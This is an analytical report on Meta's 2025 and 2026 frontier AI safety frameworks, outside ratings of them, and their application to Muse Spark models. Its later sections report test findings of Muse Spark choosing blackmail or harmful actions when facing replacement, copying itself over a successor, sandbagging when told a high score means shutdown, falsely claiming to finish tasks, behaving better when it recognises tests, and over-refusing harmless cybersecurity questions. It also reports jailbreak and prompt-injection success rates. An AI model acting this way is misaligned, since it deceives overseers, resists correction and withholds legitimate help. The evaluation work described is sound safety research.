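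In practice, Meta passed much of the remaining work to developers. In the model card, it told them to perform safety testing "tailored to their specific applications" before deploying Llama 4 but, as ConductAtlas points out, set no minimum standard. Meta had trained the model on text in 200 languages and officially supported 12. Developers were responsible for safety if they used it in other languages or with more than five images at a time, the most Meta had tested. This is reasonable for a company building a customer-service tool, but it does nothing to stop someone who downloads the model to cause harm.

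Meta's argument that outsiders help to find risks is also partly right. Researchers can study an open model in ways they rarely can with a closed one, and what they learn can improve the next model. But if they discover a dangerous ability in the current model, they can only warn people about it.

### How outsiders rated the framework

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They combined the scores into four equally weighted dimensions. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%), an Emirati company whose policy SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

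Meta's strongest area was risk analysis and evaluation, where it scored 27%, one point behind OpenAI. It had the highest score for modeling how harms could come about (41%) because of its published threat scenarios. Its commitment to stop development tied for the highest score, at 50%, though the reviewers marked it down for the words "uniquely enable". Meta was much weaker on governance, at 15%. It scored 75% for its clear procedure for release decisions but 0% for internal audits.

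These scores measure what a company has promised in its framework, not whether it keeps those promises or whether they are strict enough. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. This caveat applies strongly to Meta, whose best marks were for the part of the framework that tied risk to what rivals had built. The reviewers also gave Meta 50% for recognizing that it should observe deployed models to judge its mitigations, which seems generous given how little it could observe once people had downloaded the weights.

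The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes a broader index that covers companies' frameworks, tests, current harms and governance, among other things. Experts grade each area from A to F, and the institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reports the 2024 results, from before Meta had a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, was the first of the three editions discussed here to grade the 2025 framework. The July 2026 edition came after Meta revised the framework.

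| Edition | Meta's framework | Overall grade | Rank | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None yet | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | F |
| December 2025 | 2025 framework | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | D+ |
| July 2026 | 2026 framework | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C- |

In December 2025 the institute praised Meta for having the only thresholds based on outcomes, but found that the trigger for mitigation was too high and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. It also urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. This broadly agrees with SaferAI's assessment, though the two aren't fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to examine frameworks. They differ more on how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, while the institute put Meta almost a full grade behind, partly because the institute also counted testing and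 research.

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth was due in large part to its competitors' results. Its December score of 1.10 would have been enough for fourth place in July, when the fifth-placed company scored 0.88. The panel had also changed slightly, and Meta answered the institute's questionnaire for the July edition after skipping it in December, so some of the small improvement in its score may not reflect better safety practice.

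The better grade for frameworks came with objections. Reviewers wrote in July that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", does not disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They also judged that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause.

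## What did Meta change in its framework in 2026?

Meta released its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, the next day along with Muse Spark. The document ends with a log of changes. Meta's most conspicuous edit was to its stated response to a critical risk, which changed from "Stop development" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations" in 2026. The reviewers' complaint about pausing probably refers to this edit.

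Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new version of the framework, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description of the text is mostly accurate. Much of what looks like loosening is a change of headings, and some less visible edits extend the rules to more models and dangers. The main weaknesses are lenient numerical limits and a decision process that runs through one executive.

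Version 2 still seems to be in force. Meta (2026) applied it to Muse Spark 1.1 in July. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Muse Wonder model card in October covered the same three risk domains.

### How much did "Stop" mean?

| Risk level | Heading in 2025 | Heading in 2026 | Condition in the 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
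| Critical | Stop development | Develop with Mitigations | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy | None specific to catastrophic risk |

For the high risk level, Meta changed the "Do not release" heading but kept the rule that it can't release a model until it has reduced the risk to moderate. Meta must now also validate its safeguards, which the 2025 table did not require. Muse Spark 1.1 could have been released under either version, because Meta rated it high before mitigations and moderate or lower after them.

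The change at the critical level is harder to judge. In 2025 Meta promised to pause development while it investigated and, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, not to resume until it had found adequate mitigations. The 2026 table lets development continue at "acceptable" levels of risk, without defining the term. But a stricter paragraph below the table commits Meta to continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta must therefore still stop developing a model that can't meet these conditions, though the wording has changed.

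Meta also closed an escape route. The new version drops the procedure for lowering a critical rating by adding new threat scenarios.

The clearest loss is the limit on how many people can access the riskiest models. Meta used to restrict a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts" and a high-risk model to a core research team. It now promises "heightened access controls", with no limit on the number of people. Meta says in the new text that strict limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

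Even if the conditions are similar, dropping the word "stop" also makes a breach of the rule easier to miss or explain away. Employees can tell whether a project has stopped much more easily than they can tell whether safeguards are "sufficient".

### More ways for a model to count as dangerous

Meta says in its log that "substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. This overstates the change for high risk. The 2025 test for that level was whether a model gave "significant uplift" toward a threat scenario. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a "material factor" in the outcome, and a model that gave significant uplift would usually meet that definition too.

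Meta broadened the critical level. It still covers a model that would uniquely enable a scenario once deployed, if Meta can't mitigate this. It now also covers a model that could substantially contribute to a scenario during development, for example because someone might steal its weights or misuse it inside the company. Meta also deleted the sentence that made a critical rating depend on whether the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

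Probably the most important improvement is missing from the log. Under the 2025 "net new" test, a rival's model could cause a danger to drop off Meta's list. The test's baseline is now what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so rivals' progress no longer removes a danger from the list.

In the hypothetical example of the dangerous laboratory procedure, Meta could have rated its model moderate risk because a rival's model was slightly better. Compared with a world without general-purpose AI, the same model adds 35 percentage points and looks high-risk.

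However, while Meta fixed its list of dangers, it kept its old definition of an uplift study, the main experiment for measuring them. The control group still has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so a study would again find no gain from the model in the example. The cybersecurity scenarios have a related flaw. They compare costs with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and Meta defines Frontier AI as models it is developing itself. Read literally, that puts rivals' models back into the baseline, although Meta probably didn't intend this.

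Meta made the outcomes in its framework broader in some ways and narrower in others. The first cyberattack scenario used to require a fully automated break-in at a company with the best available security. Now the target needs only typical security for its kind, and the model only has to make the attack much cheaper or faster. But the attack must also cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta defines neither term. This added requirement may be part of what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers meant by a narrower scope.

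In chemistry and biology, Meta added a scenario in which skilled groups make high-impact chemical weapons. It removed the scenario in which people with little training reliably carry out laboratory procedures, but didn't list the deletion in the log. Another scenario, in which such people succeed at "complex chemical or biological workflows", may cover the same cases.

The new rules are considerably stricter for open-weight models. Meta must now assume that attackers can retrain the model, and must train it on the dangerous subject to test how capable it could become. Since users can train refusals out of a model they have downloaded, it is hard to see how Meta could reduce a model's risk from high to moderate and still publish its weights. Meta also deleted its 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models".

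### Loss of control, and the first numerical limits

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. It tests for the failure of two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterward, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. A model could undermine evaluation by recognizing tests and behaving better in them, and it could escape monitoring by disabling or evading its monitors. AI development could also become too fast for Meta's evaluators to keep up.

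The testing has two stages. Meta first looks for basic warning signs, such as a model's ability to consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or to carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given. If Meta finds any, it tests for more serious abilities, including doing the research work of a senior engineer and reliably deceiving a monitor.

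The 2025 framework had no numerical limits. Meta now gives several:

- **Cyberattacks:** a model whose pass@10 score is below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk and won't deploy it until it has finished harder tests.
- **Biological weapons:** a model above moderate risk should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use common methods of getting around its safeguards.
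- **Loss of control:** a model that shows the warning signs should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by AI agents.

Pass@10 is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, it reaches the limit when

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.75$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.13, so a model that solves a challenge on only about one try in eight can trigger the harder tests.

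Under the harder tests, a model is rated high-risk if, for instance, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. The score that triggers safeguards is therefore much higher than the score that triggers further testing. A model could do well on most stages of an attack and still be rated moderate, though Meta lists automating a single difficult stage among the things it will test.

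The biological limit is the most worrying because a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and still meet it. An attacker who can rephrase and retry would eventually get past many of the remaining refusals. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise this one for more capable models, and also considers other evidence in its decision. But a 40% minimum is hard to reconcile with a promise to reduce the risk to moderate.

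The limits for loss of control also look lenient, especially if the second test counts the share of cases in which a model misbehaves. Still, Meta is better off publishing numbers, because outsiders can compare them with its results and argue that they should be higher.

### Withheld tests and public reports

Under one new rule, Meta withholds "specific" tests of dangerous abilities, refusals and behavior from the teams that train its models. If Meta does this properly, those teams can't tune a model to pass them the way they tuned Llama 4 Maverick to please LMArena's voters. Meta doesn't identify the withheld tests, so outsiders can't check how much of a safety result depends on them.

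The rules for modified models are weaker. A version with "non-material" fine-tuning or new tools keeps the original's risk rating and needs no new report, even if the change increases its abilities in a risk domain. This is sensible for small updates, since Meta would otherwise have to repeat the whole process every few weeks. But it also lets Meta decide which variants are different enough to test again, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable.

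Meta must publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, open or closed. The report must include the risk rating before and after mitigations, the evidence for both, results for comparable models, and how much time and access the testers had. It must also disclose unwanted behavior that training encouraged, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system. Meta's one page on these risks for Llama 4 would fall far short of this standard.

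The rules are looser about when a report must appear than about what it must contain. A report should appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which doesn't have to mean the same day. Muse Wonder came out with a model card, and Pogorelec quotes Meta's promise that a full report "will be available soon". Customers and outside researchers can therefore use a model before they can read the full case for its safety.

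### Would the new definition have covered Llama 4?

Llama 4 was too far behind its rivals to count as "frontier AI" under the 2025 definition. A new or substantially modified general-purpose model now counts if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in at least one of the three risk domains.
- It is reasonably likely to be more capable than the most advanced models in at least one of them.
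- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without mitigations.
- Meta used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The first condition would almost certainly have covered Maverick. It scored 4 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B on Epoch AI's index, and Meta promoted it as a major advance. The index measures general ability, not skill with weapons or cyberattacks, but Meta would have struggled to argue that its new flagship was unlikely to beat its predecessor in any risk domain.

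The compute condition would not have covered it. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations used in training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training adjusts the model afterward. Meta's model card gives about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. For Behemoth, the table uses the 30 trillion tokens that Meta's launch post gave as a minimum for its overall training data, because Meta published no separate figure.

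| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 2% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 52% |

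Errors in the token counts hardly matter for the two released models. Each has 17 billion active parameters, so Meta would have needed about 980 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The estimate for Maverick leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth, which helped to train Maverick, but the two together come to only 54% of the threshold. Only Behemoth's position is in doubt, since 58 trillion tokens would have been enough for it to reach the threshold.

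The table also shows why compute alone is a poor test of danger. Llama 3.1-405B took about 17 times as much compute to train as Maverick but was less capable. If Meta can now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, as Fortune reports, it could build an equivalent model with about 0.2% of the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will increasingly fall below any fixed compute threshold, and Meta will have to rely on the three capability-based conditions to identify them.

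The third of these should become more useful over time. Because Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before mitigations, any later model that is at least as advanced counts as frontier AI, even if it is cheap to train and well behind Meta's best.

### Who decides

Meta's framework now names two positions as decision-makers instead of an unspecified "leadership team." Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises, together assign a model's risk level. One passage then lets either of them approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The two also approve changes to the framework.

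Wang therefore oversees the tests, the rating, the release and the rules, and is also responsible for making Meta competitive. *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Wang told Axios Muse Spark 1.3 was "very competitive with frontier models", a normal claim for the head of an AI lab. Meta's finance chief had also told Wang that the lab's first model "has to work". Wang would have made any decision to hold a model back, despite having the greatest need to release it.

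This arrangement has some advantages over the old one. If a release goes wrong, everyone knows who approved it, and Wang can delay a model and assign more people to test it. The framework also requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power for the job.

The framework lacks a clear way to overrule Wang. Meta requires a companywide risk review before each launch and has a separate governance team, but it doesn't explain what happens if the reviewers disagree with Wang. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general but has no stated role in approving models. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to Wang and the Director as well as the governance team, which is a serious flaw if the complaint is about Wang or the Director.

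Rivals have also left the final decision to executives, but with more outside checks. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together and had to inform the board and a separate trust before going ahead. That officer, Jared Kaplan, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so Meta isn't alone in combining the two roles. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, an internal safety group advised management, and the board could reverse management's decisions.

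### Legal reasons for the revision

Much of the new text looks like a response to California law. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its transparency rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's post about its own compliance. Brookings counts Meta among the five to eight companies the law covers. By the estimates above, neither of the released Llama 4 models would have brought Meta under the law, so Meta is presumably covered because of larger or newer models.

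| SB 53 | Meta's 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Counts models above $10^{26}$ operations, including later training | Uses the same number and also includes later training |
| Treats evading human control as a catastrophic risk | Adds loss of control as a risk domain |
| Requires a public summary of risk assessments by the time of release | Adds preparedness reports |
| Requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | Adds internal-use risk reports for "relevant authorities" |
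| Requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change | Adds a change log and promises to justify changes |

The law also requires anonymous channels for employees' concerns and forbids retaliation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Meta added both.

Meta's new framework also resembles SB 53 in its details. SB 53 covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute", which is close to Meta's new "material factor" test. The law exempts information that people can easily get elsewhere, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model". Meta's new baseline similarly excludes general-purpose AI. Meta doesn't credit the law for any of this, but so many parallels are unlikely to be a coincidence. The law probably accounts for several of the changes that made the framework stricter.

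In other places Meta's framework remained vaguer or narrower than the law. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while Meta doesn't put a number on "large-scale". The law also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta lists as emerging risks without setting thresholds, arguing that materials are harder to obtain than knowledge.

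SB 53 may have encouraged Meta to soften its headings, though it did not require this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. But a large developer must now comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. "Stop development" was a voluntary promise in February 2025. By January 2026, breaking it could have been illegal, which would have given Meta's lawyers a reason to remove it.

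Anthropic avoided this problem by writing a separate compliance document for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so that the policy can go beyond the law. Meta uses one document for both legal compliance and voluntary commitments. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about four minutes of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, so the fine would not have worried Meta, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might have.

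No Meta publication confirms this explanation, but it fits the edits better than competitive pressure does. A company that mainly wanted to release models faster would have weakened the conditions for deployment. Meta removed the most absolute language but kept those conditions and tightened some of them.

European rules probably also had some influence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold that California and Meta use. By the estimates above, that would cover Llama 3.1-405B and Behemoth but not Scout or Maverick. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, but its new rule for reviewing the framework closely follows the code's wording. The rule calls for a review every twelve months or when Meta has "reasonable grounds" to think that the framework's adequacy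 or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The Act still applies to companies that didn't sign the code, and *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Meta's paperwork for Muse Wonder in Europe depends on whether it publishes the weights.

The effect of these laws is harder to separate from that of ordinary imitation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state bills that passed were mostly modest and "mirror industrial practice", so a company copying its rivals' policies would have written much the same text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added misalignment and autonomous replication to their frameworks during 2025, so Meta had good reason to include loss of control by April 2026 even if California had never passed a law. SB 53 requires neither the withheld tests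 nor the numerical limits, so these are harder to attribute to the law and are the best evidence that Meta's safety staff had some influence of their own on the revision.

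## How has Meta applied the new framework to its Muse models?

Meta first used the 2026 framework for Muse Spark, which it released on April 8, the same day it published the framework. It rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons without mitigations and "moderate or lower" with them. Muse Spark 1.1 got the same final rating in July, although by then Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyberattacks as well. Muse Spark met all four of the framework's numerical limits for safeguards and behavior, three easily and one narrowly, but some of the tests behind these results are weaker than one would assume from the scores.

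### What outsiders could check on launch day

Meta presented the new framework and a safety report on Muse Spark together in a post on April 8, but the full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28. In the post, Meta gave conclusions without numbers. It described "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" and said the model lacked the autonomy to become hard to control. It didn't mention the report's most important finding, the model's high rating for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations.

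Help Net Security's *Meta's Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026) repeated Meta's claim that the model stayed within safe margins, but did not say how wide they were. The report gives that information, and one of the margins was 2.3 percentage points.

Twenty days probably still counts as "timely" under the framework. The delay did less harm than it would have with an open-weights model, since Meta could have changed or withdrawn Muse Spark at any time. Before the launch, Meta had also given early versions to a small percentage of users of its products, after preliminary risk tests and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

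The report Meta eventually published was far better than anything it had released about Llama 4. It has about 55 pages on catastrophic risks, compared with one page for Llama 4, and includes many results that make Meta look bad. Meta is less open about ordinary content safety, saying it met internal standards but giving no figures.

### From high risk to "moderate or lower"

To rate the model before mitigations, Meta used a "helpful-only" version that it had not trained to refuse. The model did much better than human experts on several tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Other tests covered "bottlenecks", the practical problems that usually stop people from carrying out an attack. Meta graded the answers by how much they would help, and they were at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. Outside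 consultants who reviewed a sample agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

An open-weights model that Meta does not name did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12 tasks. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark gave attackers nothing they couldn't already download, and rated it moderate. Under the new framework, Meta judged the answers against fixed standards, so the other model's performance did not lower the rating. The revision therefore seems to have affected the rating the first time Meta used it.

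Three kinds of mitigation then brought the rating down. Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refuses dangerous requests. Other systems try to detect and deter people who keep asking, and to spot worrying patterns in a user's behavior over a long period. Meta keeps most of the details secret so that attackers can't use them, so refusals are the main evidence outsiders can judge.

The table compares Meta's results with the limits in its framework. Meta measured the rival models' scores itself, and the limits don't apply to those companies.

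| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: refuses dangerous biology questions | At least 80% | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| BioTIER: lowest score under five types of attack | At least 40% | 92.6% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 56.4% |
| MASK: stays honest under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment: takes harmful actions | At most 50% | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

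BioTIER has 501 questions, so a refusal rate of 98.0% means that the model did not refuse about ten of them. By Meta's standard, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have failed the first test. However, Meta tested its own finished product with all its filters, while it tested the rival models through developer interfaces, which can lack the protections in those companies' consumer apps. The comparison therefore probably favors Meta, though 98% is a good result in its own right.

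The second row is less impressive than it looks because the attacks weren't a serious test of a model's safeguards. Meta applied five fixed methods of disguising a question, such as putting it into a poem. GPT-5.4 refused 76% to 92% of the disguised questions, compared with 75% when Meta asked them plainly. Under the framework, Meta should consider attackers who use state-of-the-art methods even when a model is closed, and the chemical and biological results in the report don't meet that standard. Meta says it may add attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

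Meta did run adaptive attacks in a broader test of prohibited content. They succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark was tested without Meta AI's filters, and in April the public could reach it only through a chat window, where automated attacks are much harder to run. A determined person would still probably have got more prohibited content out of Meta AI than the BioTIER scores suggest.

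The safeguards also led Meta AI, in its default mode, to refuse 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Meta was willing to annoy some legitimate users to block dangerous ones, at least in this area.

Meta focused on the spread of known weapons and postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological ones, which it considered less relevant to a chat assistant. It promised to complete that assessment when a later deployment called for it. In July, Meta gave developers direct access to Muse Spark 1.1, but it again cited only the two outcomes that involve known weapons when it gave that model a high rating. This made no difference to the rating, which was already high, but it could matter for the choice of safeguards.

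Meta also tested a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives it the same ratings as the standard version, both before and after mitigations. The longer-reasoning version had a lower honesty score on MASK, at 82.5%, so Meta shouldn't assume that one variant's results hold for another. Meta reported this lower score, whereas with Llama 4 it had advertised the score of a different variant from the one it released.

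### Why Meta rated cyber risk moderate in April

Muse Spark had useful hacking skills but could not combine them into a complete attack. In Meta's testing, it solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, with one try at each. At that rate, it would almost certainly solve 75% of the challenges in at least one category within ten tries, the threshold at which the framework calls for harder tests. Meta ran harder tests, and Muse Spark solved 70% of the isolated challenges but completed none of the ten attacks that required moving through a network from start to finish.

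Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model on two of its own challenge sets, according to an update Help Net Security added on April 17. The model's moderate rating looks right. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market, scored 93.0% on Cybench.

### The score just under the limit

In the Agentic Misalignment test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company's plans conflict with its assigned goal, or that someone is about to replace it or restrict what it can do. It can protect its goal or position only through blackmail, corporate espionage or an action that would lead to someone's death. A safe model takes none of these actions in any of the test's 234 scenarios.

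Meta reports that Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases. The difference between that score and the 50% limit is equivalent to about five scenarios. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42.8% to 52.5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate above the limit. If the error is normally distributed, the distance to the limit in standard errors is

$$z \approx \frac{50-47.7}{4.85/1.96} \approx 0.93$$

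This implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the true rate is over 50%, before considering any other evidence. The framework doesn't specify whether just the score or the whole confidence interval has to be under the limit.

Whether the limit applied is also debatable. Meta uses it only for models that show the framework's basic warning signs, which it calls checkpoints. Muse Spark did not reach the checkpoint for two-hour software tasks, since it scored only 42.9% on a set of tasks that take more than one hour. It also couldn't do a hidden second task without neglecting the main one, where its success rate fell from 81.7% to 49.2%.

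But the framework lists a third checkpoint, the ability to do selectively badly in a test when told to. Meta instructed Muse Spark to underperform on chemistry and biology questions while answering general questions normally. Its scores fell by 32 percentage points on the chemistry and biology questions and by less than half a point on the general ones. This looks like what the checkpoint describes, so the 50% limit arguably did apply. Meta then ran a harder test, in which Muse Spark tried to hide what it was doing and a simple monitor caught it more than 90% of the time. That supports the moderate rating for loss of control, however one reads the rule about the limit.

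Meta considered the risk "not yet applicable" because Meta AI could not act as an autonomous agent. This was reasonable in April, when the assistant could not send email and so could not use it to blackmail anyone.

Meta published the framework together with Muse Spark, which it had already tested, and nothing public shows whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the score. The limit is lenient enough to raise the suspicion that Meta chose it afterward. Two of the three leading rivals scored zero, so a limit of 10% would still have been lenient by comparison, but Muse Spark would have failed it.

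The other limits suggest that Meta didn't choose them to make Muse Spark look good. Meta asks for only 40% on MASK, and Muse Spark scored 89.1%, so Meta could have asked for 80% and the model would still have passed. It seems at least as likely that Meta picked loose round numbers for all these tests. It calls the numbers illustrative and subject to revision. Dated drafts of the framework would show which explanation is right.

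Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%. Meta had said in April that it was working on the problem, and it lowered the rate before letting developers build agents with the model, which is when the risk became real. The underlying tendency may remain despite the low score. The test is public, so Meta could have trained the model on similar situations, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better there than elsewhere.

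### Tests that the model recognized

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The testing organization Apollo Research reports on its *Scheming research* page that Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed. According to Meta, the model often called Apollo's scenarios "alignment tests", named organizations such as Apollo in its reasoning, and explained that it was choosing the safe action because this was a safety test. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell genuinely good behavior from behavior meant for the testers.

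Some of Apollo's results were still worrying. Without any strong pressure, Muse Spark misled or concealed something in 8% of cases on average, and in 30% of cases when given impossible coding tasks, which it falsely claimed to have finished. When Apollo told it to pursue a goal at all costs and let it discover that a successor would replace it, the model often copied itself to another server and overwrote the successor. Apollo designed these scenarios to provoke such behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Apollo reported low rates of covert deception for another leading model, GPT-5.4, but declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

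Meta followed up with its own study. It used another AI model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that Muse Spark suspected a test, then compared its behavior with and without those signs. The signs were more common in public tests (17.6% on average) than in Meta's unpublished tests (about 1%). Muse Spark's training data may have included information about the public tests, or Meta's unpublished tests may be more realistic.

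In its summary, Meta says it found an effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. This makes the effect look rarer than it was, because the 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness in the first place. The detailed comparison covers nine (Meta's text says ten), so the effect appeared in about a third of them. In all three cases the model did better when it suspected a test:

- It correctly declined to answer 82% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise, on questions that have no proper answer.
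- It made up the contents of missing images 14% of the time, compared with 32%.
- It scored 87% rather than 82% on following the right instructions when instructions conflict.

This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behavior, because a question with an obvious trick is easier both to recognize as a test and to get right. The method also misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

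Meta concluded that evaluation awareness had not affected the decision to launch. This conclusion is convincing for chemical and biological risk. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in at most 2.1% of its answers on any of those tests. Even if it did hide some of its ability, Meta still gave it a high rating.

Deliberate underperformance is more of a concern for the cyber rating, because Meta rated Muse Spark moderate on the grounds that it performed poorly, and tested for deliberate underperformance only in chemistry and biology. In those tests, the model's scores fell by about 4 percentage points on average when Meta told it that a high score would get it shut down. Apollo found underperformance at a rate of 32% in a different setup that spelled out how scores would affect deployment. A 4-point drop couldn't explain Muse Spark's large deficit on Cybench, and Meta saw no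 sign that the model would underperform deliberately without such prompting. The cyber rating was therefore probably right too, but Meta could have had more evidence for it.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and access for developers

Developers had expected to build on Muse Spark soon after April. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had repeatedly postponed the API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. Meta opened the API on July 9 with Muse Spark 1.1. Its reasons for the delay aren't clear, but the model became much harder to misuse in the meantime.

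In April, Meta said it would improve the model's resistance to attacks before letting it act more independently. In July, it reported large improvements. Attacks meant to extract prohibited content succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2% for the original Muse Spark on the same version of the test. Instructions hidden in material such as emails took control of the model in 0.7% of attempts, down from 11.9%. Both July figures are for the model alone, without protections that Meta or a developer might add, and are close to those of the best rivals.

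The model had also become better at hacking:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: self-contained hacking puzzles | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
| CyberGym: known flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| CyScenarioBench: long, realistic attacks | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

Muse Spark 1.1 had nearly caught up on the puzzles but remained far behind on realistic attacks. Meta decided that it could not rule out a high rating, so it added safeguards, even though it could have used the last row to argue for another moderate rating. This is how the framework should work when the evidence is mixed, and it is the best example so far of Meta choosing the more cautious rating.

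The new safeguards seem strong. In a test that Meta designed, attempts to get help with cyberattacks through chat succeeded 2.8% of the time with Meta's model, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta is likely to do best on a test it wrote according to its own rules, but its model also had the lowest rate on a public test, at 6.9%, compared with 48.4% for GPT-5.5 and 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The model wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless cyber questions, down from 11.0% for its predecessor, so Meta did not get these results simply by making it refuse everything.

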